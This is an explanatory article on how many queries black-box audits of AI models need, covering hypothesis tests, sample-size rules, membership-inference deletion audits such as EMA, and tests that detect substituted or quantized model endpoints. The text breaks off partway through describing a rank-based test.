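# How many queries a black-box model audit needs, and when small query sets fail

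## What a black-box audit decides and what its queries are for

In a black-box audit, an auditor checks an AI model, called the target model, only by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing its weights, code or training data. Auditors may be a company's own staff, an outside firm it hires, or third parties such as regulators and journalists. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because an auditor cannot tell how the finished model behaves from its training data, training code or architecture alone. They compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts.

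Each input the auditor sends is a query. The inputs sent in one audit form the query set, of size n. The query budget is the largest number of calls the auditor can afford or the provider allows. Queries cost money, and some need a human to grade the answer, so auditors want n to be small. The smallest n that gives a reliable verdict depends on what the auditor wants to know, which is usually one of four things.

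An audit can test whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) does this by comparing the model's behaviour on a suspect set, which a data owner believes was used in training, with its behaviour on a validation set that the developer could not have used. The signal from any single text is too weak to decide the question, so the method combines signals from as many as 1,000 held-out texts. Many of these signals are losses or perplexities (measures of how well the model predicts a text), so a strictly black-box auditor, who sees only the text the model returns, has to find a substitute for them.

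*Is this the advertised model?* *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) from three unofficial resellers of commercial models. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which matches an endpoint's responses against those of known models. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Such a gap shows that the endpoint does not reproduce the official model, but not which model is answering. A provider may swap the model on every request (substitution) or on only a fraction ε of requests (dilution).

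An audit may check whether a model treats groups differently. Typically, the rates at which the model selects members of two groups must differ by no more than some tolerance. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a way to check this on language models with few queries. The auditor keeps every stand-in model that reproduces the target's scores so far, and tracks how the range of possible group differences narrows as the target answers more queries.

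*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) expresses how often a model does something forbidden as the average of a yes/no rule that the auditor applies to each output. Claims about frequency can therefore be analyzed with the simple, long-established statistics of means.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

An auditor sees only some of the responses the target model could give, so the verdict is an inference from a sample. Cen and Alur treat it as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, a claim to keep unless the evidence against it is strong enough. For the advertised-model question, the null in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) is that the endpoint's responses follow the same distribution as the genuine model's. In dataset inference, the null is that the developer did not train on the suspect set.

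The auditor computes a p-value from the responses, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the definition includes those other assumptions. A small p-value can mean that the null is false or that another assumption failed, and it is never the probability that the null is true. The auditor rejects the null when the p-value is at or below a cut-off α, often 0.05, chosen before the audit begins.

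The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a verdict of violation when the model complies, and a miss is a verdict of no violation when it doesn't. If the null hypothesis is that the model complies, α caps the false-alarm rate. Power, the probability that the test rejects the null when the null is false, is then 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of a miss.

A test's power depends on how far the truth lies from the null hypothesis and on how many responses the auditor has. According to *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), any two of power, sample size and effect size determine the third. When the sample is small and the violation is modest, power is low and the test usually fails to reject the null.

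Suppose a rule allows at most 10% of a model's responses to contain some forbidden content, and the target model produces it in 20% of responses. The auditor sends ten queries. A model exactly at the limit gives three or more bad responses about 7% of the time, so to keep false alarms under 5%, the auditor must fail a model only if it gives at least four. The target model gives four or more in only 12% of audits and passes the other 88%.

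If the null is reversed, the auditor presumes the model non-compliant until the responses show otherwise. A model at the 10% limit gives ten clean answers about 35% of the time, so ten clean answers are weak evidence of compliance. At a 5% cut-off, the auditor cannot clear even a perfect model with fewer than 29 queries. With the same ten queries, an auditor who presumes compliance passes most violators of this size, while one who presumes non-compliance fails every compliant model.

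The choice of null hypothesis also affects who has a reason to supply evidence. The rules for New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, call for "statistically significant" bias audits but do not specify the null. Cen and Alur point out that if the null is compliance, an employer does best by releasing as little data as possible. Under that null, an audit of a compliant tool also has no proper way to reach significance, because a result is significant only if it rejects the null.

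When a test does not reject its null hypothesis, the cautious conclusion is that the alternative has not been shown. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) treats such a result as inconclusive rather than as clearing the model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) goes further and tests two nulls, one for the model and one for the auditor. The model's null is that its score stays at or above a required level on every admissible set of cases. The auditor's null is that the sets the auditor presents eventually all fall below that level. At most one of these can be true, so if each test has a false-rejection rate of at most α, the chance of any false rejection across the pair is also at most α. If neither null is rejected, the auditor can report that there was not enough evidence to decide.

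### How many queries a given difference requires

Let p now stand for the true fraction of responses that break the rule, and suppose the auditor draws n responses independently. Each response is a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p), and averaging n of them divides the variance by n. The observed fraction therefore varies from audit to audit with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is its standard error. This is sampling error, the error due to seeing only some of the possible responses. It is largest at p = 0.5, where 100 queries give a standard error of 5 percentage points and 400 give 2.5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, illustrates the scale with a model that scores 65.5% on a 5,000-question benchmark, where the standard error is 0.7 points. A gap of two points between two models on a few thousand items is often within the noise, as *evalci* (2026), a paper on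 a software library for such comparisons, points out.

To plan an audit, the auditor turns this around and solves for n:

n ≈ (z₁₋α + z₁₋δ)² σ² / Δ².

Here Δ is the smallest difference from the null value that the auditor wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the score on a single response, which is at most 0.5 for a yes/no score. The false-alarm rate is α and the miss probability is δ. A standard normal variable falls below z_q with probability q, so z₀.₉₅ = 1.645 and z₀.₉₀ = 1.282.

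The threshold must lie z₁₋α standard errors above the null value to keep false alarms at α, and z₁₋δ standard errors below the true value to keep misses at δ. The distance between the two values is therefore Δ = (z₁₋α + z₁₋δ)σ/√n, and solving for n gives the rule. To test for differences in either direction, the auditor replaces α with α/2, as in Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*. The following numbers assume 5% false alarms, 90% power and σ = 0.5.

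| Difference Δ | Queries, one direction | Queries, either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 54 | about 66 |
| 0.1 | about 214 | about 263 |
| 0.05 | about 857 | about 1,051 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of queries needed. The same rule gives the smallest difference that a fixed n can detect, which is about 0.65 for n = 5. This figure is rough because the normal approximation is poor for so few responses. To detect a violation with five queries, an auditor must find inputs on which the violation moves the score by about that much, or on which responses vary far less than σ = 0.5 assumes.

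When the null and the true rate have clearly different variances, each z needs its own σ. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, calculates the sample size needed to detect a rise in a defect rate from 10% to 20%, again with 5% false alarms and 10% misses. The required sample is 102, or 112 with a correction for small samples. The auditor in the example above had ten queries, about a tenth of that number.

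A cooperative model owner can do part of the auditor's work. In one protocol from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, resolving a gap g still takes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, but the owner performs them and the auditor checks only on the order of 1/g.

### When the auditor finds nothing

The standard error breaks down in a common case. If none of the n responses breaks the rule, the observed fraction is zero, and so is the standard error computed from it, as though the auditor had become certain. A better approach is to look for the highest rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. The chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

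(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and hence n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which says that if no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations without complications. For an auditor, a hundred clean responses, meaning responses without a violation, are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean responses. With only five, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%.

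### Prompts, samples per prompt and reference data

Published audits report several numbers that readers can easily mistake for n, the size of the query set. If an auditor sends each of m distinct prompts r times, then n = m × r. Repeating prompts matters because language models usually answer with some randomness. The auditor compares the target's responses against separate reference data, which consists of N data items or model outputs of known status.

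Gao and colleagues' test reached a median power of 77.4% against altered models with "just 10 samples per prompt", but there were 25 prompts, so the audit took 250 queries, plus 250 responses from the genuine model. Their main method of computing the p-value also required repeated draws from the genuine model, to see how the test statistic behaves when the audited model is unaltered. An auditor can avoid these extra draws by shuffling the two samples together instead, possibly with some loss of power.

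For a fixed number of queries n, the average score is most precise when every query is a new prompt. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the average is (B + W/r)/m, where m is the number of prompts, r is the number of answers per prompt, B is the variance between prompts, and W is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Repeating prompts shrinks only the W/r term. If the target's success rate is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a fixed number of prompts, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third compared with one, and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running 100 randomly chosen items ten times each and comparing the two variances to find where repetition stops helping.

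New prompts also have to be independent. One reading benchmark in Miller's examples has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

Repeating queries many times can make trivial differences statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two trivially different wordings 168,700 times each. The model answered yes about 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other, a difference that is statistically clear but of no practical interest. An auditor who samples one wording many times learns a lot about the model's answers to that wording but very little about its answers to others.

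Repeating a prompt makes sense when the auditor wants to recognise a model rather than measure an average over its uses. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, repeatedly send a single prompt asking for random digits or strings, because models differ in which ones they tend to produce.

### Calibration

The auditor needs to know what innocent responses look like before judging the target's responses. Calibration means using reference data to set the threshold at which a response, or the whole audit, counts as suspicious. A small example with invented numbers can follow Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method for detecting substitution.

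An auditor plans to send 20 queries to an endpoint and score each response by how much it differs from the genuine model's output. The auditor first collects 2,000 responses from the genuine model, groups them into 100 batches of 20, and averages the scores in each batch. The 95th-lowest average is 0.62, which the auditor sets as the threshold. The endpoint fails if its 20 responses average more than 0.62. Five of the 100 genuine batches exceeded that value, so an endpoint serving the genuine model should fail about 5% of the time. The batches have to be the same size as the planned audit because averages of 20 scores vary less than single scores.

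The audit uses n = 20 queries and N = 2,000 reference responses. With only 20 reference batches, the threshold would have depended on the one or two highest averages and could easily have been wrong. Unsuitable reference data cause a similar problem. For example, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) stresses that the p-value in dataset inference is meaningful only if the validation set was unseen in training and comes from the same distribution as the suspect set. Both problems produce calibration error, which, unlike sampling error, does not go away with more queries.

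### Three answers to "how many queries?"

Published methods and claims imply three different answers to how many queries an audit needs, though researchers aren't divided into organised camps. The first is that a few well-chosen queries, perhaps as few as five, are enough, because the right inputs make a violation plain in almost every response. The second is that an audit needs hundreds or thousands, because the differences that matter are often small or appear in only a fraction of responses. The third is that the number of queries matters less than the comparison data, because an auditor with a bad threshold can keep collecting responses and still reach the wrong verdict.

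## An experiment that measured where small query sets fail

Suppose several hospitals pool their scans to train a diagnostic model. One hospital later leaves and asks the others to remove its data from the model as well as from their databases. Liu and Tsaftaris (2020), in *Have you forgotten?*, proposed a test an auditor could use to check whether such a model retains the withdrawn data. The violation here is retained data, and the query set is the withdrawn data itself, so n cannot exceed the number of items that the person or hospital contributed.

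The test requires two extra models of the same design as the target. The auditor trains a query model on the withdrawn data, and a calibration model on other data from the same field that include none of the withdrawn items. All three models then classify the withdrawn items, and the auditor notes the probability that each model assigns to the correct label. For each model, the auditor plots the share of items at or below each probability. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) distance between two models is the largest vertical gap between their curves, and it lies between 0 and 1. The test uses a ratio of two such distances:

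ρ = KS(query model, target model) / KS(query model, calibration model).

A target that trained on the withdrawn data should respond to them much as the query model does, which makes the numerator small. The denominator corrects for similarity between datasets by giving the distance expected from a model that trained on similar data but never on these items. The auditor concludes that the target has forgotten the data if ρ is at least 1, and that it has not if ρ is below 1.

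Liu and Tsaftaris tried this with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, as the withdrawn data and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the calibration data. The ratio was 0.08 for a target trained on MNIST, and 1.09 or more for targets trained only on part of SVHN. Adding a tenth of MNIST to the SVHN training data lowered the ratio to 0.09. On heart scans from two types of MRI scanner, a target trained on the calibration data plus a tenth of the withdrawn scans had a ratio of 0.75, which was closer to 1 but still correctly below it. The query sets contained 60,000 digits and nearly 8,000 scans, and every verdict was right.

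Liu and Tsaftaris wrote in their conclusion that they "did not explore the effect of the query dataset's sample size." They added that the cumulative distribution remains a robust measure in small samples, but reported no experiment testing this. There is some reason to doubt it, because with five items each curve rises in steps of 0.2, so both distances are multiples of 0.2 and their ratio is very coarse. The auditor would also have to train the query model on those five items.

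### Ensembled Membership Auditing

A year later, Huang, Li and Li (2021) reported in *EMA* that the ratio can fail even with hundreds of items. On chest X-rays, the ratio was at least 1.19 for every set the target had trained on, so the audit labelled each one "forgotten". Their replacement, Ensembled Membership Auditing (EMA), needs no model trained on the query set. It builds on membership inference, guessing from a model's output whether a particular item was in its training data.

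1. The auditor splits the reference data into a training part and a test part, and trains a calibration model on the training part with the target's own training algorithm.
2. The auditor computes three metrics for every reference item. Correctness is 1 if the calibration model picks the right label and 0 if it doesn't. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the right label. Negative entropy is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one label, whether or not that label is right.
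3. For each metric, the auditor picks the threshold that best separates the two parts. The criterion is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of training items at or above the threshold and the share of test items below it.
4. The auditor sends the query set to the target model and computes the same metrics on its outputs. An item that reaches the threshold on any one metric counts as a member of the training data and scores 1. An item that falls short on all three scores 0.
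5. A two-sample t-test compares this list of ones and zeros with an equally long list of ones, which is what a perfectly memorised set would produce. If the p-value is at or below α = 0.1, the auditor concludes that the model does not retain the data.

The null hypothesis is therefore that the target trained on the query set. As in the earlier ten-query example where non-compliance was presumed, a small query set produces false alarms, here against owners who deleted the data.

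For the MNIST experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a small three-layer neural network on 10,000 digits, which they divided into five query sets of 2,000. They added a sixth set of 2,000 MNIST digits that the network had never seen, and a seventh of 2,000 SVHN images. The reference data were another 1,000 MNIST digits. To imitate poor reference data, they left a share of these digits clean, added random noise to half of the rest and rotated the other half.

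The medical experiment had the same structure. The target was ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, trained to tell pneumonia from normal lungs on 4,000 images from COVIDx, a public X-ray dataset. Five query sets of 800 images each came from those training images. The two unused sets were 800 other COVIDx images and 800 X-rays of children from a different dataset. Here the reference data were 4,000 images, and noise was the only damage.

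With query sets of full size, EMA judged all seven sets correctly in both experiments, even when half of the reference data were damaged.

### What happened as the query sets shrank

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues repeated the audit with query sets as small as five, for six levels of calibration quality. The five sets that the target had trained on gave p = 1.00 in every cell, at every size, in both experiments. The interesting cells are those for unused data, where a correct audit returns 0.10 or less. These are the p-values for the unused MNIST digits:

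| Clean share of reference data | n = 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

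Huang and colleagues conclude that EMA is correct above 200 queries, and that at 200 or fewer it suffers if the calibration data are imperfect. The first conclusion fits the table, although they tested no size between 200 and 500. The second is too generous, because small query sets fail even when the calibration data are entirely clean. With clean data and 50 queries, the p-value is 0.16, which gives a false positive, and the same error occurs at 20 and 5 queries. All eighteen cells in the table at 50 queries or fewer are wrong, compared with one of the six at 200.

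The SVHN images gave p = 0.00 at every query count, even five. So the same audit of the same model needed hundreds of queries for one unused dataset and no more than five for another.

The X-ray results fall between these extremes:

| Clean share of reference data | COVIDx, n = 200 to 800 | COVIDx, 50 | COVIDx, 20 | COVIDx, 5 | Children, 20 | Children, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
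| 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Huang and colleagues state the threshold as "above 20" queries, and it holds at 50, the next size they tried. At 20, the audit is wrong about the unused COVIDx images in two of six table cells, one of them with clean calibration data. At five, it is wrong about both unused sets in every row. They call the method "quite robust even with a very small query dataset", which is fair for 50 queries but not for five. With five X-rays, the audit returns "retained" for all seven sets, whatever the target trained on, and five of those verdicts happen to be right.

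### Why the audit needs three "not a member" verdicts

Huang and colleagues don't explain where their two thresholds come from. The following derivation uses only their published formulas, but it is not in their paper.

Let k be the number of items, among the n in the query set, that score 0 and so count as "not a member". The average score is 1 − k/n, which differs from the average of the all-ones list by k/n. The variance of the scores is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)), and the all-ones list has no variance. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

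|t| = (k/n) / √(k(n − k)/(n²(n − 1))) = √(k(n − 1)/(n − k)).

For k = 1 this is exactly 1, whatever the size of the query set. For k = 2 it is a little over 1.41 in a large set, and for k = 3 a little over 1.73. A large sample needs |t| of at least 1.645 to reach p = 0.1. The audit therefore needs three "not a member" verdicts before it can conclude that the data are gone, and three are enough for any query set of at least three items. With none, the p-value is 1. The formula gives these p-values for the other cases:

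| "Not a member" verdicts | n = 5 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The unused MNIST set failed at 50 queries with clean calibration data because only two of its 50 digits counted as "not a member".

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) later re-implemented EMA in *A unified method to revoke the private data of patients*, as part of a tool for removing patients' data from models. For query sets of 100, they report p-values including 0.157, 0.0817 and 0.0436. The formula gives the same values, to the last digit, for two, three and four verdicts respectively.

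The number of queries now depends on how often unused items produce a "not a member" verdict. Call this rate q. When q is small, the number of such verdicts roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean nq, and the chance of at least three reaches 95% when nq is about 6.3. So

n ≈ 6.3/q,

which is roughly 210 queries for q = 3% and about 30 for q = 20%.

We can estimate q for the MNIST audit from the published results. With clean calibration data and 200 queries, p = 0.01 corresponds to six or seven verdicts, or 3% to 3.5%. Huang and colleagues also tried a K–S test in place of the t-test on the full 2,000 digits. For lists of ones and zeros, the K–S distance is k/n, so their p-values of 0.08 to 0.27 correspond to 63 to 80 verdicts, or 3% to 4%. If q is 3.5%, the audit clears an unused set about 3% of the time with 20 queries, 25% with 50 and 97% with 200, which is very nearly the pattern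 in the MNIST table.

The six cells for the COVIDx X-rays at 20 queries correspond to between one and five verdicts each, about 16% on average. With q at 16%, 6.3/q is about 40 queries, which is consistent with the method being unreliable at 20 queries and working at 50.

### Accurate models are harder to clear

The rule in step 4 explains why q is so low for MNIST. An item counts as "not a member" only if it fails on all three metrics, and one of those metrics is correctness. Correctness is always 0 or 1, so its threshold must be 0 or 1 as well. Balanced accuracy is higher with a threshold of 1 whenever the calibration model does better on its training items than on its test items, as it usually does. Every item that the target classifies correctly then counts as a member. Only misclassified items can count as "not a member", so q cannot be higher than the target's error rate on unused data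 of that kind.

It can be lower. If the target confidently misclassifies a digit, the negative entropy is high, and the digit may pass as a member on that metric alone.

SVHN was easy for the same reason. A network trained only on neat handwritten digits misreads most house numbers, so q is high. For p to round to 0.00 with five queries, at least four of the five images must have counted as "not a member". The children's X-rays also come from a different dataset, but that task has only two labels, so guessing is right about half the time. This may be why five queries weren't enough.

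If the threshold for correctness is 1, an auditor can calculate a minimum query set from the target's accuracy before sending any queries. Zhou and colleagues' MNIST model was 96.2% accurate on test data, so q is at most 3.8% and a reliable audit needs at least about 165 queries. Their p-values for unused digits, averaged over five runs, were 0.73 with 10 queries, 0.074 with 100 and 0.00002 with 500. The average at 100 queries is correctly below 0.1, but two of the five runs could still have been false alarms, because a run that fails to reject has a p-value of at least 0.157. Their tissue image classifier was less accurate, at 85.4%, and its average p-value for 100 unused images was 0.006.

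A model with 99.5% accuracy would need at least 1,260 queries. The better a model performs on new data, the more withdrawn data its owner must have for this audit to confirm a deletion.

Zhou and colleagues retrained their MNIST model from scratch on three quarters of its data, leaving out 100 particular digits. Retraining without an item is the surest way to remove it, but the audit still concluded that the model retained the digits, because it judged only two of them "not a member" (p = 0.157). When they left out 1,000 digits, p was about 0.00000001. They advise hospitals to collect deletion requests and process them in batches. That makes the audit workable for an institution, but not for a single patient who wants to check one X-ray.

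### What poor calibration data do

Calibration affects q through the other two thresholds. A model trained on noisy or rotated digits is likely to be less sure of its answers, so thresholds set from it will tend to be low. More of the target's mistakes will then clear them and be counted as members. The audit gets fewer "not a member" verdicts from the same queries, so n has to rise.

The MNIST results at 200 queries are partly consistent with this. Converted back into verdicts, the results from the cleanest calibration data to the dirtiest are six or seven, at least eight, six or seven, three, one, and six or seven. If Huang and colleagues used the same 200 digits in each row, sampling error cannot explain the differences, because only the thresholds changed. But the dirtiest calibration data produced about as many verdicts as the cleanest. And the 60% row, which produced one verdict in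 200 queries, must have produced at least eight in 500 to reach p = 0.00. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new calibration model for each size.

On the X-rays, damage to the calibration data may even have helped. The clean row is among the worst at both 20 and five queries. In the K–S version of the test with all 800 unused COVIDx images, clean calibration data gave p = 0.02, which corresponds to about 60 "not a member" verdicts. Every damaged version gave p = 0.00, which requires roughly 70 or more. This may be because a model trained on noisy images memorises them, assigns very high confidence to its training items and so produces high thresholds.

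In this experiment, the quality of the reference data used for calibration changed the verdict at sizes where the audit was already close to its limit, 200 queries for MNIST and 20 for the X-rays, but made no difference at 500 and above. The quantity of reference data may matter less for this method, since Zhou and colleagues varied the calibration set from 100 to 5,000 items and saw no effect on how well the audit separated used from unused data.

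### When the query set is too large

Because three verdicts are enough at any n, large sets can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the target trained on 2,000 items but fits three of them so badly that they fail all three metrics. The p-value is then 0.08, and the auditor concludes that the model does not retain the data, although it learned 99.85% of the items well. This is a miss, and more queries make it more likely. α does not prevent it, because α caps wrong rejections only if the null hypothesis describes used data accurately, and here the null hypothesis is that the model fits every training item.

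This never happened in the 2021 experiments, because both target models fitted their training data so well. None of the 10,000 training digits or 4,000 training X-rays counted as "not a member", which is what a p-value of 1.00 means.

This happened when Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller MNIST network, with about 156,000 parameters instead of 672,000. On digits from its own training data, the average p-value was 1 with 100 queries, 0.34 with 500, 0.42 with 1,000 and 0.086 with 2,000. The last figure means a verdict of "removed" for data that the network had learned from. By the same arithmetic as before, at least three of the five runs behind that average reached the wrong verdict.

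For such a network the audit works only within a range of sizes. If m is the rate at which used items count as "not a member", the chance of three or more stays below 5% only while nm is under about 0.82. The query set must therefore satisfy

6.3/q ≤ n ≤ 0.82/m.

The smaller network was 95% accurate on test data, so q is at most 5%. Its average p-value at 2,000 queries suggests roughly three verdicts per 2,000 used items, or m = 0.15%. The usable range is then about 130 to 550 queries at best. If q is less than about eight times m, no query-set size works.

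Partial deletion causes a similar error. If an owner must delete 2,000 digits but removes only 200, then at q = 3.5% those 200 produce about seven "not a member" verdicts, and the audit will almost certainly report that the whole set is gone. Huang and colleagues tested only sets that the target had used completely or not at all. Liu and Tsaftaris tested mixtures, and their ratio correctly stayed below 1 when the target had trained on a tenth of the withdrawn data.

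*Is EMA Robust?*, by Alag, Huang and Li, two of whom were among EMA's original developers, reports a pattern of false negatives on large datasets when the model's owner uses dropout, pruning or MemGuard. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, pruning removes some of its connections, and MemGuard adds noise to the model's outputs to hide which data it trained on. All three can make training data look less familiar to the model. The false negatives are probably cases where EMA judged used data to be unused, as the three-verdict rule would predict for large sets.

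*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reverses the null hypothesis of earlier work and presumes that a document was not in the training data until the evidence shows otherwise. It compares the suspect documents' scores with those of real documents known to be absent from the training data, rather than with an ideal list of ones. This presumption suits a publisher who wants to prove that a developer used its books. In a deletion audit, however, it would let retained data pass as deleted when the query set is small.

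### How far the result generalises

Each cell in the size tables appears to come from a single run, because the p-values above 0.01 all match a whole number of verdicts, and averages over several runs would rarely do that. A repeat could easily change the results at 200 MNIST queries, but the failures at 20 and at five follow from the formula for any q near 3.5%.

The figures of 200 and 20 are for two small models from 2021. *A Dataset Auditing Method for Collaboratively Trained Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended EMA to more X-ray collections and to skin images, but those are also classification tasks with a fixed list of labels. Zhou and colleagues say they could not test their tool on large language models. A broader objection to the approach is that membership tests aim to identify members with confidence and, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in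 *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, are poorly suited to confirming that an item is not a member.

The relation n ≈ 6.3/q is likely to generalize better than either number. It applies to any audit whose verdict depends on collecting three telling responses, whatever the model.

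## The case that a few well-chosen queries are enough

An auditor needs fewer queries if each response reveals more. In the deletion audit, n was about 6.3/q, so raising q from 3.5% to 35% would cut the query set from about 180 items to 18. Similarly, under the planning rule for averages, with 5% false alarms and 90% power, raising Δ/σ from 0.2 to 1 cuts n from about 214 to nine.

This ratio depends partly on the target model and partly on the auditor, who decides which prompts to send and how to score the responses. The argument for small query sets is that good choices can replace hundreds of extra queries. Active fairness auditing relies on the same idea, choosing each query based on earlier answers. Most of the evidence, though, comes from audits that check whether an endpoint serves the advertised language model. In these audits, the auditor often has a genuine copy of the model and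 can tune the audit in advance.

### Scoring partial matches

Gao and colleagues used ordinary prompts and improved the scoring. Each of their 25 prompts is a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, and the model continues it for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The test compares the endpoint's responses with the genuine model's using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two responses to the same prompt are. If x and x′ are responses from the genuine model, and y and y′ are responses from the endpoint, then

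MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average over prompts and responses. When the endpoint serves the genuine model, responses are as similar across the two samples as within them, and the MMD is zero. When it serves something else, responses tend to resemble others from their own sample more closely, and the MMD is positive. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the estimated MMD is larger than 95% of the values that pairs of genuine samples produce.

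The obvious kernel is 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data it would reveal any difference between two models, but it fails in small samples because long responses almost never repeat. Ten responses from each side give 190 pairs per prompt, or 4,750 pairs over 25 prompts. If two 50-token continuations match once in 10,000 pairs, the auditor should expect about 0.5 matches in the whole audit. If there are no matches, the estimate is zero whether or not the models differ.

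Gao and colleagues used a Hamming kernel instead, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Each pair of responses contributes up to 50 token comparisons, rather than one comparison that almost always fails. With the same number of queries on the multilingual Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match test detected a model with its weights compressed to 8 bits in 4% of trials, and the Hamming test did so in 79%. The exact-match test did better on coding prompts, where it detected 4-bit compression in 77% of trials, probably because models often write the same short piece of code.

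Results varied widely around the median power of 77.4%. These are the detection rates for five of the models with 250 queries. Quantization compresses a model's weights to fewer bits, and a watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.

| Genuine model | Watermarked | 4-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
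| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A test that ignored the data would reject about 5% of the time, so the test has almost no power in the last two cells of the 8-bit column. It is also weak at distinguishing a 16-bit model from the 32-bit original. Its power there rises slowly with more samples, although other tests eventually reach full power. The Hamming kernel compares how often each token appears at each position, so it cannot detect a difference in how tokens combine if those frequencies stay the same.

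Commercial endpoints often return plain text rather than tokens, so a live audit has to compare characters, which makes changes harder to detect. For Llama-3 8B, power with 250 queries fell to 62% against the watermark, 38% against 4-bit weights and 30% against 8-bit weights. With 1,250 queries, it was at least 96% against all three. Swapping in a different model was much easier to detect. Even when comparing characters, 250 queries were enough to detect every swap between model families in every trial, and power fell below 100% only for swaps within the Llama family.

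In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies, and 11 failed. The researchers accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as genuine, so their test's weakness at detecting 16-bit models did not matter. Auditing the most expensive endpoint with one set of prompts cost at most $0.93, and auditing the cheapest with three sets cost less than two cents in total.

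Those prices appear to cover a single sample of about ten responses per prompt. To reduce noise, Gao and colleagues ran each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half led to a rejection. The published verdicts therefore rest on up to ten times as many responses as those prices appear to cover. A pass was weak evidence, because the live procedure rejected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B in no more than 7% of tests on any set of prompts.

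### One response per prompt

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that requires only one response from the endpoint for each prompt. The test works for models whose weights anyone can download, because the auditor has to run the genuine model locally.

1. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts to the endpoint once, and to the local model 100 times.
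2. The local model scores every response by its log-rank. For each token in the response, the auditor looks up its position in the local model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so a response made up entirely of first choices scores zero.
3. For each prompt, the auditor finds where the endpoint's response falls among the 100 local ones. A response that scores higher than 37 of them gets a rank of 0.37, and a random draw settles ties.
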